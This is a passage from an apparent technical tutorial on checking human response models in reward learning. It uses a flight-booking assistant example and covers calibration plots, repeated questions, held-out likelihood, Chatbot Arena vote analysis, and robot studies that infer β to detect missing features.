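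The assistant could instead be uncertain about whether Alice is biased. If it gives equal prior probability to the two descriptions of her, one with a value of $2 and the other with a value of $3, its belief stays at 50:50 however many questions it asks on the site. Its average estimate of the cost of a red-eye is then $2.50, and it can predict that more answers of the same kind won't change this.

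Showing the fares in plain type would help. Alice would then have a 50 per cent chance of taking a day flight that costs $2 more if her value is $2, and a 73 per cent chance if it is $3. If the true value is $3, about 20 independent answers would typically raise its probability from 50 to 90 per cent. This inference depends on the assumption that plain type removes the distortion without changing her preferences. Alice's answers can't prove that, but it is easier to defend than the assumption that she was never biased.

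## Checking a response model before relying on it

A belief about the reward can narrow even when the response model is wrong, so the modeller has to check the model separately. The modeller can start with checks that need only a computer before taking up the person's time.

### Recovering known weights

The programmer picks weights and a β, has a program answer the planned questions using the softmax rule, and runs the inference on those answers. The estimates should approach the true values as answers accumulate. If the true values are drawn at random from the prior, 90 per cent intervals should contain the true values about 90 per cent of the time, as they nearly did in Shen and colleagues' simulations.

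Failure may point to a bug, such as a reversed sign or a price entered in cents instead of dollars, but the problem can also lie in the choice of questions. Suppose the assistant asks Alice only about day flights that cost $2 more than the red-eye, and tries to learn both β and w, the value she places on avoiding a red-eye. Someone with w = $3 and β = 1 takes the day flight 73 per cent of the time, and so does someone with w = $2.50 and β = 2, so no number of answers to these questions can tell them apart. Adding day flights that cost $4 more would distinguish them, because the first person would take those flights 27 per cent of the time and the second only 5 per cent. Even then, ten questions at each price difference leave a standard error of about 50 cents on w, so the programmer may want to plan more questions.

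Much of the evidence for reward-learning methods comes from simulations in which a program generates answers using the same formula as the likelihood that interprets them. Success in such a simulation shows that the software works, but it is no evidence about how people answer. Mindermann and colleagues, who used the same β to generate and to interpret the answers, proposed user studies to find out how accurately real designers answer.

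Researchers commonly tune the simulated β until about 95 per cent of the answers agree with the true reward, as Ellis and colleagues did. This gives a plausible error rate, but the errors may be unrealistic. If the reward gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, half of the wrong answers come from the closest 6 per cent of pairs, where a mistake matters little. At a gap of one standard deviation, the chance of a mistake is only about 1 in 60,000. A real person who is right just as often, but whose mistakes come from misreading the screen, would get 1 in 20 of the pairs with that gap wrong.

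A harder test simulates answers with one model and interprets them with another. Suppose the simulated Alice has w = $3, β = 5 and a lapse rate of 0.1, and the assistant assumes β = 5 with no lapses. If it asks only about day flights that cost $2 more, its estimate of w settles at $2.56. The programmer now knows that a plausible error in the model can lower the estimate by $0.44.

### Asking the same question twice

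If Alice picks one option with probability p and answers independently each time, she agrees with herself on a repeat with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)²

A person's self-agreement rate, a, is how often she gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. If her answers are independent and follow a logistic model with β = 1, a is 61 per cent when the two options differ in reward by $1 and 91 per cent when they differ by $3. The modeller can measure a without knowing her reward weights, and it limits how well any model can predict her answers. If a is her average agreement over a set of questions, no model can correctly predict more than a fraction (1 + √(2a − 1))/2 of her answers in the long run. For example, if she agrees with herself 90 per cent of the time, a model can predict at most 95 per cent of her answers.

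If Alice repeats her earlier answers less often than the fitted model predicts, that suggests that β is too high or that her preferences are changing. Repeating them much more often is also a sign of a problem. For example, if the model predicts 61 per cent agreement and the observed figure is 95, either she remembers her earlier answers or she has a settled preference that the model's features don't cover and that it treats as noise.

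Two studies of moral choices show how to space the repeats. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), groups of 30 and 82 people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some cases repeated in every session. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a similar task and repeated six cases both across sessions and twice within each session, which can help to separate noise from change. If people answer consistently within a session but not between sessions, their preferences have probably shifted, and lowering β would be the wrong response.

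### Predicting answers the model hasn't seen

With enough real answers, the modeller can hold some back, fit the model to the rest and score its predictions on those held back. The usual score is the held-out log-likelihood, the average of log P(answer) over the held-back answers. A model that gives each of two options equal probability scores −0.69. Even the correct model scores below zero when the person is noisy. If Alice takes the better flight 73 per cent of the time, it averages −0.58. The modeller therefore compares the score with those of other models, such as a fixed error rate, a softmax rule with lapses or a model with an extra feature. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a model that combines random answers with several underlying rankings, although it applies it to choices made by language models, not people.

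A model that scores worse than a coin toss has failed badly, often because β is too high. At β = 10, Alice's mistake on the first red-eye question lowers the total log-likelihood by 10, about as much as guessing 14 answers by coin toss would.

Holding back a random fifth of the answers makes an easy test, because the model was fitted to similar ones. Holding back all the answers about some pairs of options, or all the later answers, is closer to how the agent will use the model.

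Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, ran all three tests on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Their main dataset has 1.8 million votes on 129 models. Arena gives each model one score and uses the softmax rule to turn the difference between two scores into the odds that one model beats the other.

Single votes were hard to predict. When voters could also declare a tie, Arena's model scored about −1.05 per vote, while guessing equally among the three outcomes would score −1.10. A correction for related models, with six extra parameters, improved the score on a random fifth of the votes by only 0.001, almost entirely by predicting ties better. More flexible models with hundreds of extra parameters gained at most 0.0002 overall and did worse than the plain softmax rule on pairs they hadn't seen.

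### Comparing predicted and observed frequencies

A calibration plot can reveal errors that don't show up in the average score. The modeller groups the held-out answers by the probability the model gave to a particular choice, then checks how often that choice was made in each group. When the model gives the day flight a 70 per cent chance, Alice should take it about 70 per cent of the time.

| What the plot shows | Likely cause |
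|---|---|
| Choices are more lopsided than predicted | β is too low |
| Choices are less lopsided than predicted | β is too high |
| Frequencies level off short of 0 and 100 per cent | Lapses |
| Predicted even splits come out 60:40 for the left-hand option | A habit of picking one side |

A group of 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a plot for one person is usually too rough to interpret. The modeller can instead fit a single slope by regressing the choices on the predicted log-odds. The slope should be 1. A higher slope means the predictions are too close to 50%, and a lower one means they are too extreme.

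On held-out Arena votes between related models, the slope was 1.09. Bakshi and colleagues traced this to near-copies. For each kind of pair, they fitted a multiplier on the log-odds implied by the scores. Relative to unrelated pairs, the multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model (95 per cent interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3 per cent implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller set of votes on newer models.

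A voter's errors about two similar answers may largely cancel, as Alice's would for two tickets to the same seat. Differences in taste between voters could also produce the pattern, and Arena's data can't distinguish the two explanations. A single calibration plot of all the votes would hide the problem, since about 89 per cent of them compare unrelated models. The modeller should therefore make a separate plot for each kind of question that matters.

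The evidence is weaker for choices among more than two answers. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Only one pair of models clearly showed the effect from the bus example, in which adding a near-copy takes choices from the option it resembles. It is also unclear whether the Arena result carries over to reward models, which score individual answers to a given prompt. In an older set of human choices between summaries, pairs written by the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone.

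Pooling people's choices can also hide errors. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. The pooled choices followed a softmax curve with a slope of 1.14, but individual slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 2 units, the pooled curve predicts 91 per cent correct answers, while the individual slopes imply 71 per cent for the least sensitive person and 99.6 per cent for the most sensitive. These were judgements of fact, so differences in taste can't explain the spread.

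Another check doesn't need fitted weights at all. Under the softmax rule with one β, the log-odds around any loop of options must sum to zero:

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0

Suppose, as in an example from Xing, that A is better than B and B is better than C, but people notice the difference between B and C much more easily. They pick A over B 55 per cent of the time, A over C 55 per cent and B over C 73 per cent. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A then sum to about 1. The softmax model requires a sum of 0, so no set of rewards fits. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 110 in total and B wins 118, so the softmax fit ranks B first, although the majority is right about every pair. Xing found that the sums around such loops in the Arena votes differ from zero by more than sampling noise can explain.

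### Looking for surprising answers

The agent can record the probability it gave each answer before updating on it. Suppose the assistant has asked Alice 40 questions and was 90 per cent sure of her answer each time. It should expect about four wrong predictions. Nine or more would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so nine would be good evidence that β is too high or that the model is wrong in some other way.

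The next step is to see what the surprises have in common. If seven of the nine involve a distant airport, which appears in only a quarter of the pairs, the airport probably belongs in the feature list, because chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 750 times. Someone who tries 20 such explanations will find one this striking by luck about 3 per cent of the time, so it is worth checking the pattern on new questions. Surprises scattered evenly over the features, including some where one option was far better, look more like lapses.

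This check is harder when an agent chooses its questions by information gain, because most of its later questions are close calls, where no answer can be surprising. The agent should also ask some questions that it expects the person to find easy.

### A low β as a warning

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, made this kind of check part of the learning. Their robot infers β along with the weights, whose length they fix at 1. The inferred β is high if some set of weights explains what the person did. Otherwise, the person's behaviour looks close to random under every set, so the inferred β is low and the robot learns little from the behaviour. The robot can also stop and ask what the person meant.

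For demonstrations, twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to the table. The robot considered nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 and 19 sets of weights on three features, which were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. It approximated the softmax denominator with 1,500 sample trajectories.

When demonstrators tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred a high β and the right weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, the robot inferred a low β for every set of weights, because distance from the body wasn't among its features.

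The method failed in two cases. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. A high β therefore does not guarantee that the feature list is complete. In another task, people tried to keep the cup close to the table but lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula rewarded lowering it at once. A single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the relevant feature, but the robot identified the right weights after combining all twelve demonstrations.

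Corrections need a faster method, because the robot has to respond while it moves. Bobu and colleagues compare the push u with the gentlest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of a push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down and wastes little effort, so β is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may accidentally move it nearer the table, but this is an inefficient way to lower it, so β is low. The robot uses recorded pushes from another 12 people to convert β into a probability that the push concerned a feature in its model, and makes a smaller update when that probability is low.

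Another 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks. When the robot lacked the feature they cared about, inferring β gave significantly lower regret than a fixed β (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). When the robot had the feature, regret didn't differ significantly. This is good evidence that the method limits the harm from a missing feature, though the study was too small to rule out a modest increase in regret when the robot has the right features. The robot still didn't learn the missing preference. To use the method, a designer would also first have to record pushes and label whether each one concerned a known feature.

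#### Carelessness or a missing feature

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β can't be used to tell whether a feature is missing or the model of human choice is wrong. If Alice clicks without reading, her answers are unrelated to price and departure time. The same is true if she chooses by airport and, in the flights she sees, the airport is unrelated to either. An assistant that records only price and departure time can't tell the two cases apart.

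The assistant can tell the two cases apart by repeating questions. Suppose the fitted β is 0.2 and the assistant repeats ten questions with a predicted gap of $3. If Alice is careless, she should give the same answer about five times. If she is choosing by airport, she should give the same answer nearly every time, as long as the airports are the same. The assistant should wait long enough for her to forget her first answers.

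To find the missing feature, the assistant can offer two flights that match on every feature it records but leave from different airports. Its model predicts that she will choose each flight half the time, for any value of β. If she picks the nearer airport nine times out of ten, the feature list is incomplete.

| Cause of the low β | Same question, asked later | Same price and time, different airport |
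|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answers often differ | About an even split |
| Airport missing from the features | Answers agree | A clear preference |
| A display that misleads her about times | Answers agree | About an even split |

A misleading display produces consistent answers too, so the assistant should also repeat some questions in a different format.

### Testing the learned behaviour

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its held-out accuracy, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. To test the behaviour, Alice can compare the flights the assistant would book with those chosen by a simple alternative, such as the cheapest-flight rule or the average customer's weights, without knowing which is which. The comparison should use trips on which the two disagree. If she picked at random, she would favour the assistant's choice at least nine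 times out of ten only about 1 per cent of the time, so such a result is unlikely to be luck. If she is indifferent, answering the assistant's questions wasn't worth her time.

The test should use new trips, since a missing feature may do no harm until conditions change. It should also include options that she might reject. Merker and colleagues showed simulated motions because a real arm with a safety filter would have shown only acceptable ones. They cite research in which reward models calibrated only on acceptable behaviour gave too much reward to behaviour that people reject. Merker and colleagues assigned the goals, as did Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, so neither study shows whether people would like a robot that had learned their own preferences.

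A failure of fit can matter for one use of a model and not for another. Bakshi and colleagues' correction hardly changed Arena's ranking of the 129 models, so someone who only wants the ranking can ignore the problem with near-copies. The problem does matter to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, and the lab would do better to collect direct votes between the two. In simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

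A response model that fits the answers well can also lead to bad decisions, as it did on the booking site with fares in large red type. A blind comparison on the same pages would repeat the mistake. The assistant is more likely to find the mistake if it asks Alice after the trip whether she would have paid $2.50 more to sleep at home.
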